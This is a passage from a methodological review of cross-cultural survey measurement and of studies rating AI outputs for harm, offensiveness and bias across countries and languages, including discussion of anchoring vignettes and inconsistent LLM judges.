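Crowding at one end of a scale is less likely to explain all of Sokolov's results. Sokolov had already used a method suited to ordered categories, because nine of the twelve items have ordered answers. Crowding can also shrink a positive correlation almost to zero but cannot make it negative, and some loadings were negative. The pattern of loadings also differed among the three zones with the most developed countries, where the theory predicts high averages throughout.

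Cultural differences in understanding could explain this, but so could the question format. For the voice items, people choose a first and a second priority from a list of goals. Anyone who puts free speech first cannot put another goal on the same list first, so the format makes positive correlations between the items less likely.

A developer who suspects that a test failed for arithmetical reasons can check by comparing groups with similar averages. If about half the people in both countries agree with each item and the test still fails, crowding is not the reason. Developers could not make this comparison in many consultations, because large majorities everywhere endorse the value terms.

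### Judging an index by what it predicts

Welzel and Inglehart also reject the test on more general grounds in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015). They argue that validity should be judged mainly by "external linkage", meaning whether an index is related to the things it should be related to in theory. Their value measures, they report, explain 60 to 80 percent of the differences between countries in many indicators of development, cultural history and institutional performance. They regard the index as a sum of distinct parts, much as socioeconomic status combines income, occupation and education, so they do not expect the items to correlate within each country.

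The critics were not persuaded. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, describes trying to test an earlier index by the same researchers and finding so much non-invariance that the software could not fit the models. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel objected that scholars who insist on internal coherence often dismiss a measure even when it is strongly linked to what it should predict.

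Such links are weaker evidence than they seem, because an index can predict well even if much of it contributes little. Sokolov compared the index and its components with a measure of effective democracy in about 60 countries. The whole index correlated with democracy at .83, and choice alone at .81. Choice and equality together explained 66 percent of the differences between countries, and the whole index explained 69 percent, so the six items on autonomy and voice added very little.

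The defence also relies on individual errors cancelling out when researchers average thousands of answers, which is true of random errors but not of habits that most people in a country share. In Sokolov's example, people in two countries have equally favourable views, so both countries should average about 3.5 on a four-point scale. But if people in one country prefer extreme answers and people in the other avoid them, the first average will approach 4 and the second will approach 3.

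Shared habits can also create the very correlations that researchers were hoping to find. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, support this point with earlier research on intelligence and response styles, two simulations, and data on the choice items. A small calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose that two attitudes are unrelated across countries, but that a national tendency to agree with statements raises or lowers both averages by the same amount. If the variance of this tendency is one third of the variance of each attitude, the correlation between the two averages will be

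$$\frac{1/3}{1+1/3}=.25$$

even though the true correlation is zero.

Comparing survey averages with something measured outside the survey, such as a country's life expectancy, removes the simplest version of this problem, since a habit of agreeing cannot change how long people live. But the habit may be more common in poor countries. Average agreement would then correlate with poverty and everything connected with it, including life expectancy, even if the attitude were the same everywhere.

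Meuleman and colleagues also object that a correlation between country averages and an outside variable supports the index only if the averages are comparable, which is the point in dispute. They give two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distort the conclusions.

The reasoning is not entirely circular, however, because averages that consisted mostly of random error would not have a correlation of .83 with democracy. The index must be picking up something systematic, but the correlation cannot establish whether it is a single value, or whether the gap between two particular countries is real.

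Distortion can also be too small to overturn a result. Sokolov found that countries with higher averages on choice had fewer people willing to fight for their country, with a correlation of −.50. Correcting the averages for measurement error weakened the correlation to −.44. But choice needed the least correction of the four components, so results for the other three may be less secure.

### What counts as bias?

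Besides statistics, the two sides disagree about what counts as bias. Kusano and colleagues describe an exchange about Libya, where sex between men or between women is a crime and an overwhelming majority of people reject the survey item on homosexuality. Fischer and colleagues regard the law as a source of bias, because people may be unwilling to approve of a crime in a survey. Welzel and two co-authors regard the law as part of the sexually repressive culture that the index should measure.

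Which view is right depends on what the researchers want to know. If they are studying how far a society tolerates homosexuality in public, they can count people's reluctance to approve of it as part of the answer, but not if they want to know what Libyans privately think. A consultation is usually closer to the second case. If people in one country avoid saying that an assistant should criticise the government, the developer needs to know whether they oppose such criticism or are afraid to ask for it, but the country's average would be the same in either case.

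*Against the Mainstream*, a rejoinder by Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), maintains that failed tests are inconclusive about whether people understand items differently, because unequal averages on closed scales can cause the failures. That claim is sound, although better models narrow its scope. The rejoinder also maintains that this kind of non-invariance does not affect how well the index predicts and explains, but the evidence comes from one index and from patterns across many countries. A pattern across 60 countries can hold despite large errors in a few of them, so it gives a developer who compares only Japan and Spain little assurance that the comparison is accurate.

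### Is exact invariance worth demanding?

Kusano and colleagues trace the demand for invariance to psychologists who developed the tests largely to make the selection of students and employees fair, and who treated group differences as something to remove. Researchers who study cultures are looking for group differences, so Kusano and colleagues think the requirement is rarely appropriate for them.

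The history explains why the standards are strict, but cultural research may still need them, since a bad translation misleads people in either field. Consultations also resemble selection in that a group whose members avoid strong answers will lose influence if a developer prioritizes whichever group expresses the strongest preference.

Kusano and colleagues also tested whether adjusting for non-invariance improves a comparison. They applied alignment, the method of choosing group averages so that most items work alike across groups, to the scale on the fairness of society. The adjusted scores placed Turkey, Serbia and Greece slightly above India, although people in those three countries had rejected the statements and Indians had largely accepted them. Unadjusted averages correlated at .60 with indicators of good governance, and they predicted both governance and social mobility better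 than the adjusted scores did. Kusano and colleagues conclude that alignment removed real differences between societies.

They may be right, but the comparison depends on their theory that people in well-governed countries see their societies as fairer. If the adjusted scores were correct, the theory would have less support than it seemed to. A better reason to distrust the adjustment is that Kusano and colleagues found that 52 percent of loadings and intercepts differed. By convention, researchers trust alignment only if no more than about 25 percent do.

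Indians rated their society highly for fairness, although the country scored low on governance and social mobility. They may sincerely consider it fair, or their answering habits or the way the sample was chosen may have raised the ratings. A correlation across 30 countries cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A failed test does not make an average meaningless. In the earlier example of three statements about respect, people in country B agreed more readily with the one about polite language, which raised their overall average by 0.3 points. They do agree more with the three statements overall, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they want more respect. Dropping the politeness statement might not improve the measure, because polite language may be part of what respect means.

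Dropping items becomes more awkward with several countries. If the politeness statement works differently in B and the decisions statement works differently in C, comparing A with B uses one pair of statements and comparing A with C uses another. The two gaps then reflect slightly different things, even if both appear on one chart.

Exact invariance is not sufficient for a fair comparison either. The test can miss a bias that affects every item equally, and statements can correlate in the same way for different reasons. People in one country might want politeness, attention to their decisions and a lack of condescension because they expect an assistant to treat them as equals, while people in another might want all three because they expect it to treat them as superiors. The loadings and intercepts could be identical in both countries, so they would not reveal this difference.

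Defenders of testing accept some of this. In *Advancing Comparative Research*, Leitgöb, Kley and colleagues (2026) say that statistical models cannot prove that a scale is comparable but can expose a mismatch between theory and data. They also cite studies that link failed tests to differences in how people understood questions or concepts. In one, invariance failed for an item about pride in the country's social security system. The researcher asked people online what they had in mind and found that the meaning of "social security system" differed systematically between countries. Two other studies compared Dutch with Spanish participants and Germans with Arabic-speaking refugees.

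These studies show that non-invariance sometimes reflects different meanings, but not how often. To estimate that, researchers would also have to ask people about items that passed the test, and see whether the groups understood those items more similarly. Until then, a failure is best treated as a reason to investigate.

### What a consultation can still report

Some results of a consultation depend on who is right in this dispute, but those that involve no comparison of constructs between countries do not.

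| Result | If comparison requires invariance | If predicting outside facts is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 85 percent of Japanese participants agreed with a particular sentence | Can stand | Can stand |
| In Mexico, one statement received less support than the others | Can stand | Can stand |
| Support for a statement rose in Kenya between two rounds | Can stand if people's way of answering stayed the same | Can stand on the same condition |
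| People in Spain want respect more than people in Japan do | Needs at least partial scalar invariance | Needs averages that predict what theory says they should |
| One worldwide score for "wants respect" | Needs at least partial scalar invariance | Can serve as an index if it predicts well |
| People in every country mean the same by "respect" | Needs evidence about meaning as well as a passed test | Gains no support from prediction |

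The first three results still require decent samples and accurate translations. Changes over time are safer than gaps between countries because a stable national habit in answering affects both rounds equally and cancels out. If Kenyans always give slightly higher ratings than other people, that habit doesn't explain a rise in their ratings from 4.8 to 5.2. The organisers have to keep the wording, the answer scale and the recruitment method the same in both rounds.

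The last row matters most for developers who want to say that everyone endorsed the same value. Welzel and his colleagues give little support to that claim. If their argument is correct, a failed test does not prove that people understood the items differently, but this does not mean that people understood them the same way. A country's average can predict democracy whether or not they did.

A developer comparing Spain and Japan could not easily use prediction in place of an invariance test. Welzel and Inglehart had a theory connecting the values they studied with democracy, but nobody has an established theory of what a country's wish for a respectful assistant should predict. The developer could look at behaviour instead, by letting people in each country choose between a courteous assistant and a blunt but slightly faster one. If people in countries with higher survey averages chose the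 courteous one more often, the averages would be somewhat more credible.

That check would need many countries. With the three language groups in the invented consultation, a correlation would have to exceed .997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so even .99 could easily be due to chance. With 13 countries, as in the survey by Van Liemt and colleagues, it would have to exceed about .55. Global Dialogues reach more than 70 countries, but a round of 1,000 people includes an average of only about 14 from each, so the organisers would have to combine several rounds that asked the same questions.

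## When groups rate the same AI output differently, what differs?

In an invented comparison, an AI reply advises a user not to tell an elderly parent about a cancer diagnosis. People in country A rate its harmfulness at 4 out of 5 on average, and people in country B rate it at 3. Three things could produce this gap:

- *Another concept of harm.* People in A may count being deceived as a harm in itself, while people in B count only the distress that the reply causes or prevents.
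- *A stricter threshold.* Both groups may see deception as the harm here, but people in A call it serious at a point where people in B still consider it minor.
- *Another habit of using the scale.* Both groups may judge the reply exactly alike, but people in B avoid high numbers on any scale.

Each explanation calls for a different response from the developer. If the concepts differ, the developer has to find out which harms each group wants the assistant to avoid. If people in A are stricter, one list of harms may serve both countries, with a lower threshold in A. If people in B merely avoid the high numbers on the rating scale, the developer doesn't need to change the assistant.

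*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) summarises a well-known model of how people answer such questions. A person understands the question, recalls relevant information, forms a judgement, and turns it into a point on the scale. A different concept of the value term changes how people understand the question, strictness changes the judgement, and habits in using the scale change only the number, which is all the developer sees.

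### Evidence that would tell them apart

The three explanations predict different results if the developer asks for more than one rating.

| What the developer collects | If the concepts differ | If A is stricter | If B avoids high numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order of several replies from least to most harmful | Different orders | Same order | Same order |
| Whether the assistant should send each reply, yes or no | The groups reject different replies | A rejects more replies | No difference |
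| Ratings of something unrelated, such as the length of a text | No difference | No difference | B gives lower numbers again |
| Reasons for the ratings | Different reasons | Same reasons | Same reasons |

None of these tests is conclusive, and the explanations can all be true at once. Two groups can rank replies in the same order for different reasons. They can also agree on the order of all but one reply, which is the kind of difference that differential item functioning (DIF) methods look for. Answers to yes-or-no questions can also be skewed because some people tend to say yes.

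The reasons raters give are the most direct evidence of how they understand a concept. In an example from *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), two people chose the same category for a text but explained their choice by different factors. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) asked 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to score comments for toxicity and ableism and explain their scores. An explanation can show whether someone who gave a low score saw no insult, or saw one and thought it trivial.

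*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) found that most survey respondents treat the steps of a scale as equal or nearly so. Among the rest, the differences were mainly individual and had little connection to socio-demographic traits. This is somewhat reassuring about how people use scales, but not about differences between countries, because the study concerned the spacing between answers. People in B could treat every step as equal and still answer one step lower than people in A. The evidence on extreme and middling answers in the first section of this report suggests that such group habits exist.

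### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed a way to correct for differences in how people use a scale. Everyone rates the same fixed examples, called anchoring vignettes, on the same scale as the thing being measured. In the invented case, the developer could add a mild text, in which the assistant teases a user about a spelling mistake, and a severe one, in which it helps someone empty a parent's bank account.

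| | Mild text | Advice about the diagnosis | Severe text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in A | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Person in B | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The raw ratings of the advice differ by a point, but both people put it between the two anchors. Researchers replace each raw rating $y$ with its place relative to the person's own ratings of the anchors, $z_1$ and $z_2$:

$$C=\begin{cases}1 & y<z_1\\ 2 & y=z_1\\ 3 & z_1<y<z_2\\ 4 & y=z_2\\ 5 & y>z_2\end{cases}$$

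Both people score 3, so the gap disappears.

King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico to rate how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese participants reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election. Participants also did the same rating for five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. One, Moses, could not vote, thought nobody in government cared, and suffered in silence. Forty percent of the Chinese participants rated their own say below his. After the researchers used the ratings of the imaginary people to correct the self-ratings, the Mexicans' were higher.

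The method rests on two assumptions. The first, *response consistency*, is that a person uses the scale the same way for the anchors and the target. This could fail in the Chinese and Mexican surveys if people held themselves to a different standard than they applied to Moses. Such a failure is less of a worry with AI output, because the anchors and the target are all texts.

*Vignette equivalence* means that everyone sees the same level of the construct in each anchor, apart from random error. This assumption may fail when it is unclear whether groups share the concept being measured. Suppose people in B use the scale exactly as people in A do and also give the advice about the diagnosis a 4, but they give the teasing a 4 as well because they think it harms the user by humiliating them. Their corrected score for the advice is 2, while that of people in A is still 3. The correction makes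 the two groups appear to disagree about the advice when they only disagree about the teasing. King and colleagues acknowledge that no procedure, including theirs, can produce comparable measures where a variable means completely different things in different places.

Anchors also cannot distinguish a strict judge from a person who likes high numbers. In the table above, the person in B gave all three texts one point less, perhaps because they avoid high numbers or perhaps because they consider all three texts less harmful. The correction removes the difference either way. This is useful in another of King and colleagues' examples, where people describe themselves as "middle-aged" or "elderly". "Elderly" might begin at 40 in a country with low life expectancy, but researchers want to know people's actual age, so removing the differing thresholds helps them. But a developer who asks about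 harm may want to know where people draw the line, and the correction would remove that information.

The assumptions often fail even for topics more concrete than harm. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested them on older people's ratings of mobility and cognition in eight African and Asian countries. Neither assumption held between countries, though vignette equivalence held within some countries. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* reports mixed results from studies with written vignettes. It also mentions that imagining a hypothetical person is harder than rating oneself, and that the extra text makes surveys much longer.

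The anchor ratings themselves allow a partial check. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* notes that some participants give two anchors the same rating or put them in the wrong order. If this happened far more often in B than in A, the developer would have reason to doubt that the groups saw the anchors alike. Similar rates would not show that they did, because everyone could agree on the order but disagree about how far apart the anchors are.

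### Do higher scores mean greater severity?

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied what scores from different groups mean. Their main data came from people who had rated AI-generated images, together with their prompts, from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Experts with written guidelines had separately marked each image safe or unsafe. The researchers divided the raters by ethnicity, age and gender. According to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, the 636 raters lived in Britain or the United States, so they presumably worked in English.

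Mishra and colleagues measured two abilities. *Ordering* is whether the experts were more likely to call an image unsafe with each step up the scale. *Discrimination* is whether unsafe images get higher scores than safe ones. Suppose that, of the images one group scored 1, 2, 3 and 4, the experts called 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent unsafe. For a second group, the figure is 5 percent at a score of 0 and 50 percent at every other score. The second group can tell many unsafe images from safe ones, but the experts were no more likely to call an image unsafe if the group scored it 4 than if it scored it 1.

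Latinx and East Asian groups had the poorest ordering, but their discrimination was comparable to that of other groups. As East Asian raters' ratings rose from 1 to 3, the chance that the experts considered an image unsafe did not consistently rise. When Mishra and colleagues compared each group with the other raters instead of the experts, Black groups did worst on both measures. The researchers suggest that the crowd may miss harms that historically marginalised people perceive, whereas the experts' guidelines may cover them. A low score on these measures therefore shows that a group's ratings differ from a particular standard, not that the raters were careless.

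The researchers also analysed 107,620 comments that people had rated for toxicity. Groups that considered religion important ordered the comments less well, again relative to the other raters. Raters aged 18 to 24 did best on the two measures combined, perhaps because they knew the slang on the websites the comments came from.

In a simulation, Mishra and colleagues lowered some of the raters' scores, which reduced discrimination but hardly affected ordering. A general preference for lower numbers, or a more lenient threshold, is therefore unlikely to explain the poor ordering among Latinx and East Asian raters. A preference for the ends of the scale could explain it, and so could a different idea of what makes an image harmful. The researchers say their measures cannot show why groups differ, and they recommend interviews and other qualitative work.

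Agreement was also low within ethnic groups, ranging from 0.23 to 0.27 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between members and non-members ranged from 0.23 to 0.25, so sharing an ethnicity made people only slightly more likely to agree, if at all.

### Requests between harmless and harmful

Safety datasets often consist of obviously harmless and obviously harmful cases, which leave little room for disagreement. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) focused on the cases in between. They started from 5,692 existing prompts and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely harmless (level 0) to unmistakably harmful (level 1). An algorithm then chose 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, covering a wide range of harms and values. Nearly two-thirds of those chosen came from levels 0.4 to 0.6.

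The raters were 100 people in the United States, all working in English. Each rated all 150 prompts, which were users' requests without AI replies, from 0 to 100. To fix the ends of the scale, the researchers told them that a question about the weather in Seattle was a 0 and a request for help with trafficking children was a 100. This resembles anchoring, but the raters did not score these examples themselves, so the examples could not show how each person used the scale.

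People's ratings rose with the intended level of harm (a correlation of .59), and raters disagreed most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. A developer who tests only extreme cases will therefore see much more agreement than there is on hard cases.

People who used social media more or had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while men, political liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Together, the traits Li and colleagues measured explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, or 7 percent when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as danger to children, explained 27 percent. Knowing someone's background therefore gives little idea of how they will rate a request, even within one country and one language.

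A higher average rating among heavy users of social media could reflect any of the three explanations. Some smaller results are more informative. People who leaned towards authority and power rather than universalism and benevolence gave more weight to sexual content and less to harm to children. A habit of giving high numbers would raise both, and a habit of using the ends of the scale would strengthen both. The opposite shifts suggest that these people differ in what they regard as harmful, or at least in which harms matter most to them.

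Li and colleagues also had language models predict ratings. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of a person's own ratings, its predictions for other prompts were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when it was given the group's average ratings. The researchers present this as a gain from adapting to people's values. Some of it could equally come from adapting to how people use the rating scale, because if someone's ratings are all 60 or below, a model can predict low numbers for them without using any information about what that person considers harmful.

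### Offensiveness in 21 countries

In *D3CODE*, the largest earlier study across countries, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate 4,554 social media comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Each person saw 40 comments, and people from every region rated each comment. All the comments were in English, and participants had to report being highly fluent. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about six moral concerns, including care, loyalty, authority and purity.

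In a companion analysis of the same data, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) found significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries and 0.80 in Oceania and in East and Southeast Asia. Yet individual differences accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings, countries for 2.9 percent and regions for 0.7 percent. Country and region together made up only about a twelfth of the stable differences between people.

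Half the participants saw a definition of "extremely offensive", which included "strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language". Seeing it made the gap between regions somewhat smaller. If the regions had differed only in how they defined the label, a shared definition should have removed the gap, so this is some evidence that different definitions aren't the whole explanation. But the definition itself consists of value terms, so people in Egypt and China can both follow it and still disagree about what is rude.

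Concern about care (avoiding physical and emotional harm to others), as measured by the moral questionnaire, explained part of the regional differences, and concern about purity explained a smaller part. People who scored one point higher on care than others in their country rated comments 0.14 points more offensive.

Some of this link could come from how people use rating scales, since a person who tends to pick high numbers will score high on both the moral questionnaire and the ratings of comments. But that habit should affect all six moral concerns, and only care and purity significantly accounted for regional differences, so it probably doesn't explain the whole link. The link still doesn't show whether people who care more about others' feelings have a broader idea of offence or less tolerance for it.

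The comments on which regions disagreed most seem to offer better evidence. Most raters in the Arab countries found a complaint about transgender athletes offensive, but not an insult aimed at Christian supporters of Donald Trump. Most raters in sub-Saharan Africa found the insult offensive, but not the complaint. A stricter threshold for offence or a different habit of using the rating scale can't reverse the order of two comments. However, each comment had only about four raters per region, so some reversals would occur by chance among the thousands of comments, and Davani and colleagues picked these examples because the disagreement was so large.

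Participants could also choose "I do not understand this message". People in Oceania, North America and Western Europe chose it for about 6 percent of comments, compared with 2 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and in East and Southeast Asia. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, or have recognised that they were missing a reference. It seems unlikely that native speakers of English understood English comments less well. Some ratings from people elsewhere may be guesses about comments that others skipped.

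### Later studies in several countries

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* reanalysed eight datasets, including D3CODE and the images that Mishra and colleagues used. The researchers sorted raters into cultural zones, based largely on the World Values Survey, and modelled the rating that person $i$ gives item $j$ as

$$H_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_C^{\top}C_i+u_i+v_j+\epsilon_{ij}$$

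Here $C_i$ is the person's cultural zone, $u_i$ is how high or low that person generally rates, $v_j$ is how harmful people generally find the item, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. Cultural zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, but it reduced the unexplained differences between raters by only about 5 percent on average. The datasets differ in language, and D3CODE, which has the most ratings, was entirely in English.

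A group's habits in using the rating scale could produce such an effect as easily as a stricter threshold. The researchers also estimate that about 10 percent of items are culturally sensitive, meaning that a mixed pool of raters would probably label them safe even though people from some cultural background would consider them unsafe. For some of these items, groups may have different concepts of harm. Others may be so close to the boundary between safe and unsafe that slightly higher ratings from one group are enough to move them across it.

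In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose the best of four replies to everyday prompts, rather than rate them on a scale. Participants read professional translations in their own languages, and those in India could choose Hindi or English. The replies differed in whether they expressed traditional or secular values, and in whether they favoured security or self-expression. In every country, people's choices varied widely along both dimensions.

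These results come from choices between replies, so a habit of avoiding high numbers cannot explain them. Chance can explain some of the variation. Each person saw 20 prompts, of which perhaps seven concerned any one dimension. If everyone had chosen at random among the three replies that counted, people's scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would still have had a standard deviation of about 0.15. People also chose only the reply they preferred, so their choices don't show whether they considered the others harmful.

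Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had people in ten countries chat with the same chatbot in their native languages. On a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike, participants rated it 3.98 on average in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The difference between these two groups of countries accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in ratings. That difference could come from any of the three sources, or from differences between the conversations.

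A second experiment by the same researchers is easier to interpret because it compared people within each country, which cancels out stable national habits. The experiment varied how humanlike the chatbot was. The most humanlike version received significantly higher ratings than the least humanlike in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

Studies that cover many languages do not always use raters who speak them. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) analysed stories that language models wrote in ten languages, but all 247 people who judged whether the stereotypes in them were harmful lived in Britain. The models linked rural people with illiteracy almost only in languages associated with developing countries, and no speaker in those countries rated that link. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) uses native speakers and treats cultural appropriateness,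 including the use of honorifics, as specific to each place. However, its Bangladeshi ratings came from three trained Bengali-speaking volunteers, too few to estimate how much people in Bangladesh disagree.

### Which explanations remain

The table applies the three explanations to the main group differences in each study.

| Study | Raters' language | Another concept | A stricter threshold | A scale habit |
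|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues: ordering of images | Presumably English | Possible | Unlikely on its own | Possible if groups prefer the ends of the scale |
| Li and colleagues: average ratings by trait | English | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Davani and colleagues: regional averages | English | Possible, but a shared definition did not close the gap | Possible | Possible, but unlikely to explain the link with care |
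| *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*: cultural zones | Varies | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Zhang and colleagues: choice of replies | Local languages | Not tested | Not tested | Ruled out for rating scales |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues: country averages | Native languages | Possible | Possible | Possible |

None of these studies shows that two countries share a concept of harm and differ only in strictness. A developer would need to know this before using one list of harms with different cut-offs. A small study could test it by asking each participant in countries A and B to rate 30 replies, say whether the assistant should send each one, rate the length of a few unrelated texts, and explain some of their ratings. If people in A rejected more replies, but both groups ranked the replies in the same order, gave similar reasons and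 rated length alike, a stricter threshold in A would be the most plausible explanation.

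## Can one behavioural indicator serve every group?

When a developer scores a value automatically, the scores can differ between groups for reasons other than people's views. The model may behave differently with a user in Cairo than with one in Toronto, and the judge that scores its replies may be stricter in one language than in another. *CuBEs*, the project with the item about *usog*, examined both problems and concluded that tests which ignore culture can badly misjudge a model.

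### Where twelve countries draw the line

The project covered six risky behaviours, including political bias, implicit stereotyping and "delusional sycophancy", which means going along with a user's false or psychotic beliefs. The researchers wrote 11 questions about where these behaviours begin. One was whether presenting both sides of an issue always makes a reply balanced, and another was whether helping with a practical task endorses the belief behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote short texts that raised these questions in a local setting. Five annotators for each of 12 countries, including Nigeria, Pakistan, Germany and Canada, read 31 texts each and judged whether the AI showed the behaviour fully, partly or not at all, which gave 1,860 labels.

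Only one of the 11 questions had the same majority answer for every country, and four had opposite majority answers for different countries. For example, when asked whether an AI that invoked a stereotype was stereotyping, annotators for Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria said "yes", while the others said "partly" or "no". There may have been more than four such questions, because according to a caption in the paper, "yes", "partly" and "no" were each the most common answer for at least one country on eight questions.

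Chance could produce much of this variation. Each country's answer to a question rests on about 14 labels, from only five people. If 60 percent of people in every country would say yes and 40 percent no, then even with 15 independent labels per country, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one of the 12 countries produced a majority for no. Annotators for the same country also often disagreed. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement ranged from 0.54 for Nigeria to 0.10 for France.

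Participants in each country also judged a different set of 31 texts, from a total of 372 written by Claude, so when Nigerians said yes and Germans said no, they were judging different replies. Without shared texts, nobody can test for differential item functioning (DIF). Each possible answer also came with a pre-written reason, which may have influenced people's choices.

Four LLM judges labelled the same texts. Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers chose for the main experiment, matched the annotators' majority 67.7 percent of the time. The judges' labels varied less between countries than the annotators' did, and the researchers conclude that such judges flatten cultural differences. They may be right, but the judges also did best where annotators agreed with each other, and when agreement was as low as in France, there was hardly a national view to match.

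### A score of 8.78 or 2.72

In the main experiment, a language model played the user in conversations with 13 other models. Some conversations had no cultural setting, while others were set in one of the 12 countries. Gemini 3 Flash then scored each behaviour from 1 (absent) to 10 (strongly present). Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.78 for political bias without a setting and 2.72 across the 12 countries, so it looked far more biased when the conversations had no cultural setting.

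The first figure comes from only nine conversations, but the gap is too large and consistent to be an accident of sampling (the margin of error runs from 5.3 to 6.8 points). This gap is also the most extreme result in the study. The researchers compared 78 combinations of model and behaviour, and the margin of error excluded a gap of zero in only 14, compared with about four expected by chance.

The conversations also covered different topics. The nine without a setting dealt with American conservatives and progressives, while many of the others raised religion or the legacy of colonial rule. Eleven of the 13 models scored higher for political bias in those nine, which suggests that these conversations were unusually likely to provoke partisan replies from any model. The result is a good reason not to rely on a single test about American politics, but it does not show that Claude is more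 even-handed with Egyptians than with Americans.

The researchers ran the experiment entirely in English and did not test politeness, which they list among the subjects for later work. A developer interested in "respectful" therefore has to look elsewhere for evidence about language.

### Models that answer differently in different languages

In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) gave language models 24 questions from the European Values Study in eight languages, using the survey's own human translations. They asked each question in 5,760 versions, varying the language, the order of the options and the formatting, because trivial changes to a prompt can alter a model's answer. Only seven of more than thirty models were consistent enough to study closely.

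In every language, all seven models disagreed that employers should favour men over women. Their answers about work and family were much less uniform. Asked whether work should come before spare time, Llama-3.1-70B, the most consistent model, mostly agreed in two languages, was neutral in three and disagreed in three. Answers about having children and caring for ailing parents also split by language, while those about same-sex parents and environmental taxes did not.

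Labat and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the models' answers on discrimination and the environment consistent across languages without doing the same for the other subjects. If so, a developer who tested consistency only on discrimination would wrongly expect the model's answers about duties to parents to be consistent too. The models were fairly small and are now old, and a multiple-choice answer may not predict what a model says in conversation. Some of the differences between languages may also come from the wording of the translations.

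*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares AI advice with the values of the user's country. Three models responded to ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or to move abroad when ageing parents need help. Two LLM judges scored the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the user's country, taken from the World Values Survey and rescaled to the same range. On average, the advice scored 0.76 points more individualist than the country.

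The 0.76 figure is hard to interpret because a judge's 4 and a survey's 4 aren't measured in the same unit. The rescaling also put Japan at 5.00 on the survey questions behind four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice on those four could count as more individualist than Japan. This may help explain why Japan was the only country where the models seemed too collectivist. Nigeria scored 1.00 or 1.09 on the same four, so almost any advice there would count as too individualist. The judges' instructions also named the user's country, and a judge might rate the same sentence as more individualist when the user is described as Nigerian.

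Comparing languages within a country avoids these faults. When users named their country, Claude's advice was 0.14 points less individualist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. If the only cause were judges scoring Hindi or Japanese text lower than English, both models' scores should have shifted in the same direction. The opposite shifts suggest that at least one model gives different advice in different languages, but they are small, and neither is clearly statistically significant after correcting for testing three models.

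Another check is to use a second judge. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared advice that models wrote for a persona with advice they wrote in the user's own language. Two LLM judges agreed on the direction of 12 of the 13 overall differences, so the models' advice probably did differ, although two judges can share a bias.

### Has the model changed, or the measure?

The most direct test is to keep the replies fixed and change only their language. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated English replies into five languages for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and had six LLM judges answer six yes-or-no questions about each. Since the underlying replies were the same, any change in verdict came from the translation or the judge. One judge called a reply safe in English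 but unsafe in Hindi because it lacked warnings, which the English version also lacked.

The judges' chance-corrected agreement was about 0.9 in every language on whether the model had refused a violent request, but about 0 on whether a reply showed "cultural sensitivity". The judges sometimes took that phrase to mean mentioning local details and sometimes to mean avoiding stereotypes.

Percentage agreement can hide this kind of failure. The judges gave the same verdict on whether financial and similar advice was "safe" 74 to 79 percent of the time, but they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Two judges who each say "safe" at random 90 percent of the time will match 82 percent of the time.

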